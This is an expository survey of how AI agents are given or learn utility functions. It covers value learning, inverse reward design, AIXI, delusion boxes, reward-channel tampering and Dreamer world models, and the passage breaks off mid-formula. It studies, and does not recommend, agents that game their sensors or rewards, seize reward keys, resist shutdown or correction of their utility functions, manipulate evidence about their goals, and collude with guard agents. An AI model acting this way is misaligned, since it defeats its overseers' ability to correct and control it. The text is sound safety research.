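A private utility affects both which data an agent collects and how it uses them. If the designer changes the utility, the agent tries different moves, other agents may respond differently, and the agent's later data change. This makes it hard to compare two utilities directly.

An easier test is to take data that an agent collected under an old utility and check whether a new utility would lead to better choices from the same data. The *third premise* is that if the new utility does at least as well in this test, an agent trained on it from the start will also do at least as well as one trained on the old utility. The premise applies only when the two utilities are factored with respect to each other, meaning that they rank the agent's moves identically in any fixed context.

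Wolpert's reason is that a utility that makes good moves easier to recognise usually also produces more informative data. Subtracting the other agents' moves from G did both in the example with 101 agents.

A new utility can pass the test on old data and still do worse in training. Suppose a learner chooses moves at random but favours those with higher estimated scores, and the designer multiplies its utility by 100. If the learner has a long record collected under the old utility, it will now almost always pick the move with the best estimate, which is an improvement if the estimates are good. But a learner trained on the larger scores from the start might settle on the first move that happened to score well and hardly ever try the others.

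### Formulas with different scales

Another problem with a prior over utilities is that the agent has to compare scores from different formulas. Suppose someone rewrites formula 2 in units a tenth as large, so that A scores 0, B scores 100 and C scores 60. Formula 2 still represents the same preferences, but the expected scores are now 5 for A, 50 for B and 33 for C, so the agent picks B.

More generally, if every score under formula 2 is multiplied by k, the agent picks A when k is below 2/3, B when k is above 1.5, and C in between. This has the same effect as multiplying the odds of formula 2 by k, so with k = 10 the agent acts as if formula 2 were ten times as likely as formula 1, even though it assigns them equal probabilities. The probabilities therefore can't determine a choice until someone decides how much a point under one formula is worth under the other.

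Two utility formulas sometimes have a natural exchange rate. If two formulas for the vaccine machine assign different values to cold vaccines but the same cost to electricity, the designer can measure both in units of electricity. If they differ on everything that matters, there may be no common unit.

*Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (Ecoffet and Lehman, 2020) studies this problem for agents that are unsure which moral theory is correct. Weighting each theory's scores by its probability gives too much influence to a theory that uses small units. One solution is to divide each theory's scores by their standard deviation across the available moves. In the example, this removes the effect of k, so the agent chooses C again.

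But the standard deviation depends on which moves are available. Suppose the agent gains a fourth move, D, which scores 0 under formula 1 and −100 under the original formula 2. D is never better than any other move. The standard deviations are now about 4.2 for formula 1 and 45.7 for formula 2, so the differences between A, B and C under formula 2 have little effect on the totals. The rescaled totals are 2.36 for A, 1.55 for C and 0.22 for B. Adding D therefore makes the agent switch from C to A, even though it would never choose D.

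Ecoffet and Lehman found the same effect in a simulated trolley problem. Their agent could let a runaway trolley hit a group of people or divert it to hit one person instead. When they added a "doomsday" action that neither moral theory would recommend, the agent in many cases switched from diverting the trolley to doing nothing.

They also tested a voting system in which every theory has the same budget of votes, weighted by its probability. The doomsday action did not affect this system, but a theory's whole budget could go to the action it ranked highest, so a compromise like C practically never won. In a single decision, the more probable theory determined the outcome, however much was at stake under the other. Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem implies that no deterministic voting rule can avoid every problem of this kind. Ecoffet and Lehman suggest that a common scale might be difficult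 rather than impossible to find, and that researchers could try to infer one from people's judgments.

### Dewey's value-learning agent

Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, proposes building agents that are uncertain about their utility and learn about it as they act. The agent starts with a probability distribution over utility functions and a rule for updating it. It then chooses the action a that maximises

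Σ P(h | past, a) × Σ u(h) × P(u | h),

where the first sum is over possible complete histories h of the agent's actions and observations, and the second is over utility functions u. The agent scores each possible future using the probabilities it would give the utility functions if that future came about.

*value learners and wireheading* illustrates the idea with a drone that can take a sandwich to its owner's workplace or home. If the drone could find out which is right by sending a message, it might have reason to do so before setting off. In the example with A, B and C, a reliable answer about the formula would raise the agent's expected score from 6 to 10, so the agent would give up to 4 points to get it. An agent that was certain of its formula would expect to gain nothing by asking. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes a similar agent that treats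 rewards as evidence about the true utility.

Dewey's agent can in principle learn any utility function, but the designer has to supply the prior and define what counts as evidence. If the prior gives the true utility function a probability of zero, no evidence can raise that probability under Bayes's rule. The evidence rule, P(u | h), is just as important because the history h includes the agent's own actions, so a badly chosen rule can let the agent influence what it "learns".

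*Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) gives an example called "Cake or Death". An agent assigns a probability of 0.5 to each of two utilities, one counting cakes baked and the other counting deaths caused. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can first ask its programmers which utility is correct. If it also considers both answers equally likely, it asks, because asking has an expected utility of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, compared with 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 for causing three deaths without asking.

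A small mistake in the formula stops the agent from asking. If the agent uses its present 50–50 values to judge what it will do after hearing the answer, asking is worth only 1. The agent can also go wrong without this mistake. Suppose it can already predict that the programmers will answer "cake", but its evidence rule changes its probabilities only if it hears the answer. Asking is then worth 1, from baking one cake, while not asking is still worth 1.5, so the agent doesn't ask and causes three deaths.

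Armstrong first proposes that no action should change the expected future probability of any utility. An agent that knows it would hear "cake" must then already believe "cake". This condition isn't enough. Suppose the agent can make three of one thing or one of the other, and will find out which is which before it acts. It expects to score 1.5. If it then learns that the correct utility is the one that is harder to satisfy, it expects only 1, so it would rather not learn this. Cake and death remain equally likely, so the first condition holds. Armstrong therefore requires the condition to hold given any fact, including facts about which option is easier.

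*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) tested the problem in a small simulated world. An agent can ask either of two parents whether to become a banker or a doctor, and the first answer fixes its reward function. The reward is 10 for reaching the banker's goal and 1 for reaching the doctor's, with a penalty of 0.1 per step. In one version, the agent knew that both parents would say "doctor". It never asked, and went straight for the banker's goal. It valued this at 4.9 because it still gave each reward function a probability of 0.5. It scored −0.1 by the doctor reward function, when it could have scored 0.9.

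If the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the agent can choose its goal by choosing whom to ask. It asks the mother, because that earns it a reward of 10 rather than 1. If someone multiplied the doctor reward by 20, it would ask the father instead. The choice of units therefore determines which goal the agent adopts, whereas in the earlier example it changed a compromise.

Armstrong and colleagues propose making the correct reward function depend only on facts the agent can't change. For example, the designer could define it as whatever the mother would say if asked. An agent that already knows her answer then has no reason to ask, and asking the father can't change the goal. When the parents' answers were independent and unknown, the original agent asked the father because he was closer. It expected a reward of 5.2, but averaged 2.45 when judged by the mother's answer. The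 agent with the fixed definition asked the mother and got 5.0.

The method protects the evidence from the agent, but the designer still has to specify that evidence correctly in advance, which includes defining "asking" and "mother" in terms the agent can use. Armstrong and colleagues also acknowledge that if people can modify the learning process while it runs, the agent will almost certainly be able to influence it.

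### Inverse reward design

Designers often do write a formula, but test it in only a few situations. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, propose that an agent should treat the formula as evidence about what its designer wants. They call the written formula the *proxy reward* and assume that a designer is more likely to choose a proxy if it leads to good behaviour in the training environment. In their model,

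P(proxy | true reward) ∝ exp(β × V),

where V is the expected true reward from the behaviour that the proxy produces in training, and β measures how reliable the designer is. The agent combines this with a prior over true rewards and applies Bayes's rule.

Suppose a designer trains a robot on maps with grass and dirt, and the robot later encounters lava. The proxy reward's treatment of grass is evidence about the true reward because it affected the robot's behaviour in training, whereas its treatment of lava had no effect there. The proxy is equally likely whether the true reward penalises lava or ignores it, so the robot's beliefs about the value of lava stay as they were in the prior.

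The robot may still drive into the lava if it maximises expected reward. Suppose it assigns a probability of 0.9 to lava being harmless and 0.1 to lava carrying a 10-point penalty, and a shortcut across the lava gains 2 points. The expected gain is 2 − 0.1 × 10 = 1, so it takes the shortcut. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' model, each reward function is a weighted sum of features, so maximising the expected reward is the same as maximising a single reward function with the average weights. To make the robot's uncertainty affect its choice, they have it draw several possible reward functions from its beliefs and choose the path that does best under the worst of them. If one of these includes the lava penalty, the shortcut has a worst-case value of 2 − 10 = −8, and the robot avoids it.

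"Inverse Reward Design" tested its method on simulated maps with no lava in training and 5% lava in the test. A robot using the method entered the lava less often than one that took the proxy reward literally, even when it had no lava detector and received only 50 numerical measurements of each square. The task was harder when the designer based the proxy on a classifier trained only on grass, dirt and targets, because the classifier could mistake lava for a target.

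The problem of comparing formulas returns in a different form with worst-case planning. The worst scores for A, B and C are 0, 0 and 6, so the agent picks C. Subtracting 10 from every score under formula 2 changes the worst scores to −10, 0 and −4, so the agent picks B. This change would not affect a choice based on expected utility, but worst-case planning needs a reference outcome that has the same value under every possible formula.

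The choice of reference also determines what the agent does when in doubt, because the agent switches only to an option that beats the reference under every formula. If A is the reference, an agent in doubt stays with A. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three references and got the best results with the robot's average behaviour in training. They suggest this was because the test maps resembled the training maps. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes similar choices, including whether to apply the worst case to each state or to a whole path.

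Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge several limits of their method. A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will also avoid good things it didn't expect, such as a pot of gold. Their model treats the designer's mistakes as random, so a designer who repeats a mistake could mislead the robot. The prior also has to include a reward function close to the true one. If the robot described terrain only by its red, green and blue values, probably no weighted sum of those values would express what the designer wanted.

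The robot could reduce its uncertainty by asking questions. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) adds follow-up queries to the designer, which could distinguish lava from gold, but the method still needs a prior and a practical way to update it. Another option is a better prior. Most of what people value never shows in their behaviour, but de Font-Reaulx (2025) argues that an agent can infer much of it because human values have a rational structure. For example, if someone wants vaccines to work and freezing ruins them, an agent can infer that the person doesn't want them frozen, even if nobody has mentioned freezing. The designer would not have to list every value in advance, but the agent would need an accurate model of how people's values depend on one another and on facts about the world.

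## Utility over observations, rewards or modelled states

A utility function has to apply to something, even when the agent learns it, as Dewey's does. *Agents Over Cartesian World Models* divides each moment into four parts: the state of the environment, the agent's internal state, its action and its observation. Designers usually care about the environment, which the agent can't see directly. They can instead base the agent's utility on its observations, on a reward signal that arrives with them, or on the states in its model of the environment.

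The choice matters when an agent can affect its own observations. Suppose the vaccine machine can press an ice pack against its thermometer without losing any points, so that the thermometer always reads "cold". As before, the vaccines have a 0.5 chance of staying cold if the machine idles and a 0.9 chance if it runs the cooler, which loses it 1 point. Without the ice pack, the thermometer reads "cold" 90% of the time when the vaccines are cold and 20% of the time when they are warm.

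If the machine gets 10 points for a "cold" reading, the ice pack scores 10 and the cooler scores (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2) × 10 − 1 = 7.3. If it instead gets the 10 points when the vaccines are cold in its model, the ice pack scores 5 and the cooler scores 8. The machine's model is the same in both cases and correctly predicts the effect of the ice pack.

### AIXI

AIXI is a mathematical ideal of a learning agent, devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. At each step it takes an action and receives an observation and a numerical reward. It considers every computer program that could be producing these inputs in response to its actions, and discards any program that doesn't reproduce its history so far. Each remaining program q gets a weight of 2^(−ℓ(q)), where ℓ(q) is its length in bits, so a 20-bit program counts eight times as much as a 23-bit one. AIXI then follows the policy π that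 maximises

Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)) × R(q, π),

where R(q, π) is the total future reward that program q would give to an agent following π, up to some time limit.

The designer doesn't need to know about the states inside these programs. One program might describe the world in terms of atoms and another in terms of rooms and people, but both output a reward, and AIXI's utility depends only on the reward. If new evidence rules out the first program and leaves the second, the utility function still applies unchanged. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) describes a variant of AIXI whose model need not represent the world's state in a way that a person would recognise.

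No computer could run AIXI exactly, but the more important problem for a designer is that AIXI pursues the reward signal instead of the intended utility. Suppose people reward AIXI by pressing keys on a computer. One of its programs represents the hypothesis that reward depends on which key someone presses. Cohen and colleagues point out that this hypothesis is true, so it will probably come to dominate AIXI's beliefs. Even with accurate beliefs and correct planning, AIXI would then seize control of the keys if doing so brought more reward than doing its task.

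### The delusion box

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) studies this problem with an imaginary device called a delusion box, which lets an agent alter its own inputs. One part of each action acts on the world, and the other is a program that converts the world's output into the agent's observations. The paper considers four agents that plan as AIXI does but have different utility functions. It gives informal arguments for most of its conclusions rather than full proofs.

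The *reinforcement-learning agent* maximises a reward between 0 and 1, and it can program the box to give it a reward of 1 at every step. Let P be the probability it assigns to the box existing, and r its average reward if the box exists but it doesn't use it. Using the box gives an expected reward of at least P per step. Not using it gives at most P × r + (1 − P), which assumes full reward if there is no box. The agent therefore uses the box once P exceeds 1/(2 − r), which is about 0.67 if r is 0.5 and about 0.91 if r is 0.9. Doing well at its task only delays the switch, because exploration can bring P as close to 1 as necessary.

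The *goal-seeking agent* scores once, when its observations meet some condition, and each step of delay halves the score. Suppose it could meet the condition in ten steps without the box, or with three false observations from the box. If P is the probability that the box route succeeds, the agent uses the box when P × 2^(−3) > 2^(−10), or P > 1/128.

The *prediction-seeking agent* gets a point whenever it correctly predicts its next observation. It would make some errors predicting the real world, so it programs the box to produce an easily predictable sequence. Like the goal-seeking agent, it has to replace its observations of the world, whereas the reinforcement-learning agent can change the reward and leave the rest of its input intact.

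The *knowledge-seeking agent* tries to reach histories with low prior probability, because they rule out many hypotheses. It learns little from the output of a program it wrote itself, so Ring and Orseau argue that the optimal version won't keep using the delusion box. But this utility function can't express most of what designers want, such as cold vaccines.

Ring and Orseau then let the environment rewrite the agent's code. A reinforcement-learning agent with a delusion box can guarantee itself full reward, so the main remaining threat is a change to its code. They describe conditions under which the optimal agent behaves exactly like one whose only goal is to preserve its original program, and the reward its designers chose no longer affects what it does.

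### Utility over a learned model

*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) proposes defining utility on variables in the agent's model. This is straightforward if engineers write the model, as with the vaccine machine, but the proposal is for agents that have to learn their model.

1. The agent spends a training period exploring. It then adopts the single most probable model given its history h, which is the program q that maximises P(h | q) × P(q), with a higher prior probability for shorter programs.
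2. An algorithm searches this model for a variable that matches a description written by the designer, such as "John Smith's health".
3. The agent computes the utility of a history as u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) × u(h, z), where z ranges over the possible histories of the model's internal states.
4. It chooses actions by the expected value of this utility, including its value in future steps.

For the vaccine machine, one "cold" reading raises the probability of cold vaccines to 0.82, so the reading is worth 8.2 points. A "cold" reading caused by an ice pack leaves the probability at 0.5 and is worth 5 points.

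For this to work, the learned model has to distinguish the world from the agent's sensors. In one of Hibbard's examples, two sensors usually show a repeating sequence of seven patterns, and the agent can override them. When it stops overriding them, the sequence usually continues as if nothing had interrupted it. Something other than the sensors must have stored the position in the sequence, so the shortest model that fits the data includes hidden variables.

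Another example shows why the agent would leave its sensors alone. A switch is either on or off and takes a new random value every four steps. The agent gets a point for each correct prediction of the switch's next value. It can be certain for three steps out of four and has to guess on the other, so it averages (3 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875. If it overrides its sensor, it loses track of the switch and averages 0.5. But an agent that got its points for predicting the sensor's next reading could average 1 by overriding the sensor and choosing the readings.

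The agent in this example needs accurate observations because the switch is unpredictable. In a deterministic world, it could learn a perfect model and no longer need its sensors, so it would lose nothing by deceiving itself. Hibbard replies that the physical universe is not deterministic, but acknowledges that the two examples don't prove that agents of this kind will always avoid delusion.

The designer's description may also match several variables in the model, or none. Hibbard accepts that the method therefore requires some knowledge of the environment, but argues that using a reward signal does too. Relying on a reward makes the strong assumption that the signal from the environment correctly indicates what the agent should be doing.

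Mistakes in a model also carry over into a utility function based on it. Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, describes an agent that mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots itself in the head. Improving the model should reduce such errors, and the agent's utility function should then be updated to match. But the agent may calculate that the update would lower its expected utility under its current function, and try to prevent the change. In the earlier paper, Hibbard proves that under certain conditions an agent won't replace its own utility function. This keeps the agent from adopting a function that rewards delusion, but the same reasoning can lead it to resist a correction.

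*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* agrees that an agent has no incentive to delude itself if its utility depends only on the state of the world behind the delusion box. But an agent that is still learning which utility function is correct may try to bias the evidence towards a function that is easier to satisfy.

### Rival models of the reward channel

A reinforcement-learning agent has to work out from experience what produces reward, rather than match a description against its model. More than one explanation may fit that experience. Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne based an argument on this in their 2022 article *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward*. Cohen explains the argument in the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*.

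In one thought experiment, a magic box displays a number from 0 to 1 showing how good the world is. A camera films the display, and a computer sends the number to an agent as its reward. The agent could explain its past rewards with a *distal* model, in which the reward equals the number on the box, or a *proximal* model, in which it equals the number the camera records. The two numbers have always been the same, so the models fit the data equally well.

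An agent that acted on the distal model would try to improve the world, which is what its designers want, since the box measures perfectly how good the world is. An agent that acted on the proximal model would instead try to control what the camera sees.

The agent can find out which model is correct by holding a piece of paper with 1 written on it in front of the camera while the box shows 0.6. The distal model predicts a reward of 0.6 and the proximal model predicts 1. The agent receives 1, because the computer only processes the camera's image. People would notice the paper and switch the agent off, so to keep its reward at 1 for as long as possible, it would have to stop anyone from interfering. Cohen argues that it would keep using resources, including energy that people need to grow food, to make its reward slightly more secure.

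The argument depends on six assumptions:

- The agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as people do.
- It plans rationally under uncertainty and takes account of the value of information.
- It doesn't consider the distal model far more plausible from the start.
- Experiments are cheap.
- Some course of action open to it would give it lasting control of its reward.
- It can defeat less capable opponents who try to stop it.

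Some agents don't meet these assumptions. For a chess program, "I get reward for winning" is a much simpler hypothesis than one involving a computer on Earth that records wins. The program can also hardly test the second hypothesis by moving pieces, so it would just play chess.

Short-sighted agents may not find experiments worthwhile. Suppose an agent earns a reward of 0.6 per step by doing its task, and assigns a probability of 0.01 to the proximal model. If that model is correct, the agent could earn 1 per step by controlling the camera. Testing the model takes one step, during which the agent earns nothing. With T steps left after the test, the expected gain is 0.01 × 0.4 × T, which exceeds the 0.6 lost during the test only if T is greater than 150. An agent that cares only about its next five rewards won't run the test.

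Cohen and colleagues use this idea in an agent called BoMAI, for "Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence". BoMAI works in a sealed room with a human operator and tries to maximise its reward only for the current episode, which ends when the operator leaves. By the time it could affect the outside world, it has already received all its rewards for the episode. BoMAI has to learn this, because an agent with the wrong model might still predict that outside events affect its current reward. Cohen and colleagues prove that BoMAI eventually learns it, given an assumption for which they provide some empirical support. They also prove that BoMAI learns to earn at least as much reward as a human mentor, whom it consults less and less. But BoMAI would need to simulate the whole world along with many alternatives, so nobody could run it as designed.

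One of the interviewers suggests holding up false numbers during training and signalling to the agent that those rewards don't count. Cohen replies that if the signal were a button, the proximal model could adapt by treating reward as whatever the camera sees when nobody is pressing the button. Still, many such exceptions might make the proximal model too complicated for the agent to give it much weight, and Cohen would like researchers to explore this. With AIXI's weights, 20 extra bits would make the proximal model about a million times less likely relative to the distal one. The agent in the example above would then need more than 150 million remaining steps to justify a test, which would deter many agents but not one that plans far enough ahead.

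Using other advanced agents as guards may not work either. Cohen argues that the guards would have the same incentive to control their own rewards, so the first agent could offer to secure maximum reward for all of them.

Critics question whether a trained agent would have a model of its reward. The interviewers cite an essay by Alex Turner, *Reward is not the optimization target*, and a related post on how models don't "get" reward. On this view, reward selects agents during training and needn't be part of the world the agent models. A breeder might choose the best of ten dogs in each litter without any of the dogs learning about the selection, whereas a dog trained with treats may learn to look for them.

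Cohen gives two replies. First, an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games has to learn from its observations what counts as success in each one. Whatever those observations are called, the agent treats them as evidence about its goal and may be able to tamper with them. Second, Cohen finds it implausible that an agent could become much better than any person at maximising reward without trying to do so.

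The first reply is strongest for agents that have to discover new goals after training. It doesn't show that an agent trained on one fixed task will represent reward. Cohen accepts that an agent trained only on chess might simply try to win, and describes this as the agent believing that reward comes from winning. So the disagreement is partly about words, but whether trained networks seek reward is an empirical question.

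### Any continuous utility over histories

Another approach keeps AIXI's way of learning but replaces the sum of rewards with a utility for each possible history of actions and observations. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) work out the mathematics in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. They want users to be able to specify the utility, because maximising reward could lead AIXI to seek power at its creators' expense. Changing the utility alone doesn't remove the danger of delusion, since Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent has a utility over histories and still uses the delusion box.

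Wyeth and Hutter require the utility function to be *continuous*, which means that a long enough beginning of any history determines its utility to any desired precision. Without this requirement, there may be no best policy. Suppose an agent gets a utility of 1 − 1/t for first pressing a button at step t, and 0 if it never presses it. Waiting one more step always increases the utility, but waiting forever gives 0, so no policy is best. This utility function isn't continuous, because after any number of steps without a press, the final utility could still be 0 or almost 1.

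Another difficulty is that some of AIXI's hypotheses are programs that stop producing output. AIXI has to include them because no algorithm can identify all of them in advance. Such a hypothesis might give the next reading a 0.4 chance of being "cold" and a 0.3 chance of being "warm", and leave the other 0.3 unassigned.

Designers usually interpret the missing 0.3 as the chance that the agent dies, so they have to assign utilities to histories that end. Wyeth and Hutter propose treating it as ignorance instead, meaning that the history continues but the hypothesis doesn't predict how. Their agent considers every way of distributing the missing probability and evaluates each policy by the one that is worst for that policy.

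Their example is an agent that chooses 1 or 2 at each step and receives that number as its reward. Choosing 2 carries a 1/2 chance that the interaction ends before the reward arrives. The reward at step t has a weight of 2^(−t), so the weights add up to 1. The safe policy, always choosing 1, is worth 1. With the risky policy, always choosing 2, the agent has a 2^(−t) chance of receiving its reward at step t, so the policy is worth

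Σ 2^(−t) × 2^(−t) × 2 = 2/3.

The agent therefore prefers the safe policy if it interprets the missing probability as death and counts each lost step as zero.

The agent reverses its choice if it interprets the missing probability as ignorance and the only possible rewards are 1 and 2. In the worst case, it still gets a reward of 1 at every step the hypothesis doesn't predict. The risky policy then guarantees 1 in total, plus an extra 1 at step t with probability 2^(−t). The extra rewards are worth Σ 2^(−t) × 2^(−t) = 1/3, for a total of 4/3. Wyeth and Hutter note that the risky policy is worth more under this interpretation, and the figure of 4/3 follows from their formula.

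| Possible rewards | Interpretation | Safe policy | Risky policy | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Death | 1 | 2/3 | Safe |
| 1 and 2 | Ignorance | 1 | 4/3 | Risky |
| 0, 1 and 2 | Ignorance | 1 | 2/3 | Safe |
| −2 and −1 | Death | −2 | −1/3 | Risky |
| −2 and −1 | Ignorance | −2 | −5/3 | Risky |

The third row adds a possible reward of 0. The agent would never receive this reward while the hypothesis holds, but including it lowers the worst case enough to change the agent's choice. The last two rows subtract 3 from each of the original rewards. Adding or subtracting a constant makes no difference to an ordinary expected-utility maximiser, but it matters under the death interpretation because death still counts as zero, which is now better than continuing to receive negative rewards.

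Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that missing probability tends to match a real chance of death. They acknowledge that treating missing probability as ignorance doesn't in itself justify assuming the worst. But the worst-case rule has a computational advantage, because an algorithm can approximate the resulting values from below under fairly general conditions.

### Active inference

In *active inference*, a theory from neuroscience, the goal is itself a probability distribution. Levine writes it as g, which gives a higher probability to observations the agent should seek. A creature whose g is concentrated on a body temperature of 37°C would find cold surprising, so it puts on a coat. The surprise of an observation x is −log g(x), and the agent chooses the policy with the lowest value of

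Σ E[−log g(x_t)] − Σ I(z_t; x_t).

The first term is the total surprise the agent expects, relative to its goal. In the second, I(z_t; x_t) is how much the agent expects to learn about the hidden state z_t from the observation x_t at step t.

Without the second term, the agent would be an ordinary expected-utility maximiser with the utility function

u(τ) = Σ log g(x_t).

The conversion also works in reverse, by making g(x) proportional to e^u(x). Utilities of 10 for a "cold" reading and 0 for a "warm" one become a goal distribution that gives "cold" a probability of about 0.99995.

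The second term makes the agent value information for its own sake. An ordinary expected-utility maximiser values information only if it would improve later decisions, and working that out can require a lot of planning. The term is also part of the standard answer to the "dark room" objection that an agent minimising surprise relative to its own predictions would go somewhere dark and quiet and stay there. Ring and Orseau's prediction-seeking agent uses the delusion box in much the same way. Active inference avoids this by measuring surprise against a goal and adding a reward for information.

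But the goal still concerns observations, so the vaccine machine may use its ice pack anyway. The table shows scores for a single step, where lower is better. The scores use natural logarithms and ignore the cost of electricity.

| Action | Expected surprise if g("cold") = 0.9 | Expected information | Score if g("cold") = 0.9 | Score if g("cold") = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ice the thermometer | 0.11 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.51 |
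| Run the cooler | 0.48 | 0.11 | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| Idle | 1.09 | 0.28 | 0.82 | 0.42 |

With a goal of 0.9, the machine ices its thermometer, because the certainty of a "cold" reading outweighs the lost information. With a goal of 0.6, it idles, because idling leaves the vaccines equally likely to be cold or warm, which makes the thermometer more informative. The machine runs the cooler only if the goal is between about 0.64 and 0.66.

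If the machine placed no value on information, every goal above 0.5 would lead to the same choice, because each gives the same utility function on a different scale. But the machine does value information, and the scale sets how much it values a "cold" reading by comparison. A designer who uses active inference therefore has to choose how strong the goal is as well as which reading it favors.

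## Models that merge states the designer would tell apart

The vaccine machine could not prefer chilled vaccines to frozen ones, because its model counted both as "cold". Engineers wrote its two states by hand, so they could notice the problem. Many current agents learn their internal states from data, and those states are often long lists of numbers that are hard to read. Such an agent can represent two outcomes as the same state even when they matter very differently to the designer, and it then has to give both the same value.

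### The value of a merged state

Suppose a learned representation turns each state of the world, s, into an internal state z. The agent learns a value v for z by fitting it to the intended utilities U(s) in its training data, using squared error. The average error is

Σ P(s | z) × (U(s) − v)²,

where the sum runs over all the states that the representation merges into z, and P(s | z) is the share of each in the training data. The derivative with respect to v is −2 Σ P(s | z) × (U(s) − v), which is zero when

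v = Σ P(s | z) × U(s).

The best-fitting utility for a merged state is therefore the average intended utility of the states it combines, weighted by how often each occurred in training. This value stays correct on average only while those states keep occurring in the same proportions, which the agent's own choices can change.

Suppose a delivery robot's model registers "delivered" for every parcel that arrives. An intact parcel is worth 10 and a broken one −20. In training, the robot carries parcels carefully and 5% of them break, so it learns to score a delivery at 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (−20) = 8.5. It then calculates that it could deliver twice as many parcels by throwing them, but 60% of thrown parcels break.

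| Behaviour | Deliveries per unit of time | Share broken | Value the robot expects | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry | 1 | 5% | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| Throw | 2 | 60% | 17 | −16 |
| Idle | 0 | – | 0 | 0 |

The robot throws the parcels. It correctly predicts how many will arrive, and its delivery score was accurate for every parcel it had carried.

Retraining on the new data doesn't solve the problem. If the robot has only thrown parcels recently, the average value of a delivery falls to −8. It now expects −8 from carrying and −16 from throwing, so it idles. No value for "delivered" would make careful carrying its best option. With a positive value, throwing scores twice as much as carrying, and with a negative value, idling beats both.

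A different error measure wouldn't help either. Minimising absolute error would lead the robot to predict the median, 10, instead of the mean, so it would ignore breakages. If the robot learned the whole distribution of utilities, it would predict 10 with probability 0.95 and −20 with probability 0.05, and the average would still be 8.5. The designer could penalise the robot for throwing, but only after realising that throwing matters.

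### Where a Dreamer agent can lose detail

The Dreamer agents are a series of reinforcement-learning systems that learn a world model and then practise inside it. Morihira, Nahar and colleagues (2026), in *R2-Dreamer*, set out the parts of the third version, DreamerV3:

1. An encoder compresses each camera image into a list of numbers.
2. A dynamics model combines these numbers with a memory of earlier images and actions to form an internal state. It also learns to predict the next internal state from the current one and the agent's action.
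3. A reward predictor estimates the reward from the internal state.
4. A policy learns from imagined sequences, in which the dynamics model supplies the states and the reward predictor scores them.

Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) scaled up this approach in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*. They trained their agent, Dreamer 4, on 2,541 hours of recorded Minecraft play. It was the first agent to obtain diamonds in the game without playing it during training, although it succeeded in only 0.7% of hour-long episodes. Its policy first copied human players and then improved entirely by practising in situations simulated by its world model, so any detail missing from the simulated states or rewards couldn't affect that improvement.

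Detail can first disappear in the encoder. DreamerV3 learns its internal states partly by reconstructing the camera image, and large backgrounds dominate the reconstruction error. A crack that covers 20 pixels of a 640 × 360 image makes up less than 0.01% of it, so a model can blur the crack away with almost no increase in error. *Dreaming* (2020) reported this problem in the original Dreamer and called it "object vanishing". The problem affected small objects and thin poles, but made no significant difference on manipulation tasks with large objects.

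Morihira and colleagues tested newer agents on five control tasks in which they had shrunk the important objects, in one case to a twelfth of their usual size. Their own agent replaces image reconstruction with a training objective that matches the internal state to the encoder's output and discourages redundant features. It did substantially better than DreamerV3 on these tasks and about as well on standard ones. In both agents, the reward predictor also helps to train the internal state, which somewhat encourages it to retain information about small objects that affect reward. Hafner and colleagues instead train Dreamer 4's encoder on images alone and then freeze it, so the reward predictor can't recover anything the encoder has dropped.

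A dynamics model can lose details that the encoder kept. The memory of Dreamer 4's model covers 9.6 seconds of play, far longer than that of earlier Minecraft models. Human players could complete 14 of 16 test tasks inside the model, but items in the player's inventory were sometimes unclear or changed over time. A parcel robot with the same memory could have no record of dropping a box ten seconds earlier.

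Dynamics models can also overestimate how often actions succeed. In *MiraBench*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested 12 configurations of models that predict video of robots at work. They altered successful actions in ways that should make them fail, such as loosening the robot's grip or making it let go too early. The models often still predicted success, and this "optimism bias" was widespread. Yang and colleagues attribute it to training data that consist mostly of successful demonstrations. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* similarly warns that rare faults and safety-critical failures may never appear in a fixed set of training data. A parcel robot with this bias would underestimate how often parcels break, even if its model had a separate state for broken parcels.

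Adding failures to a world model's data can reduce how much it overestimates success. *ProWorld* (2026) uses a world model to estimate how often robot policies succeed. According to its fitted lines, a policy that succeeds 10% of the time would get an estimate of about 26% without the extra failure data and 19% with it.

The reward predictor is the last place where detail can be lost. Smolyanskiy and Shock (2026), in *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection*, trained a Dreamer-style model on 750 human-piloted episodes of LunarLander, a simple landing simulation. A crash gives a reward of −100. The reward predictor gave about −80 when the model had observed the crash, but only −7 to −10 when the model had to predict the same crash 25 steps ahead. A planner using this model therefore steers mainly by the small rewards on the way down, which favour slow, straight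 descents.

*On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) gives a bound on how much such errors can change a policy's total score. If the predicted reward is wrong by at most ε at each step, and each step counts γ times as much as the one before, reward errors can change the score by up to ε/(1 − γ). Dreamer 4 uses γ = 0.997, so an error of 0.01 per step could change the score by up to about 3.3. Errors in the dynamics model add a second term to this bound.

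More imagined practice removes random errors in the reward but not systematic ones. Timor and colleagues show that when a learner averages over K trajectories, the expected squared error of its policy update is

V/K + ‖∇B‖²,

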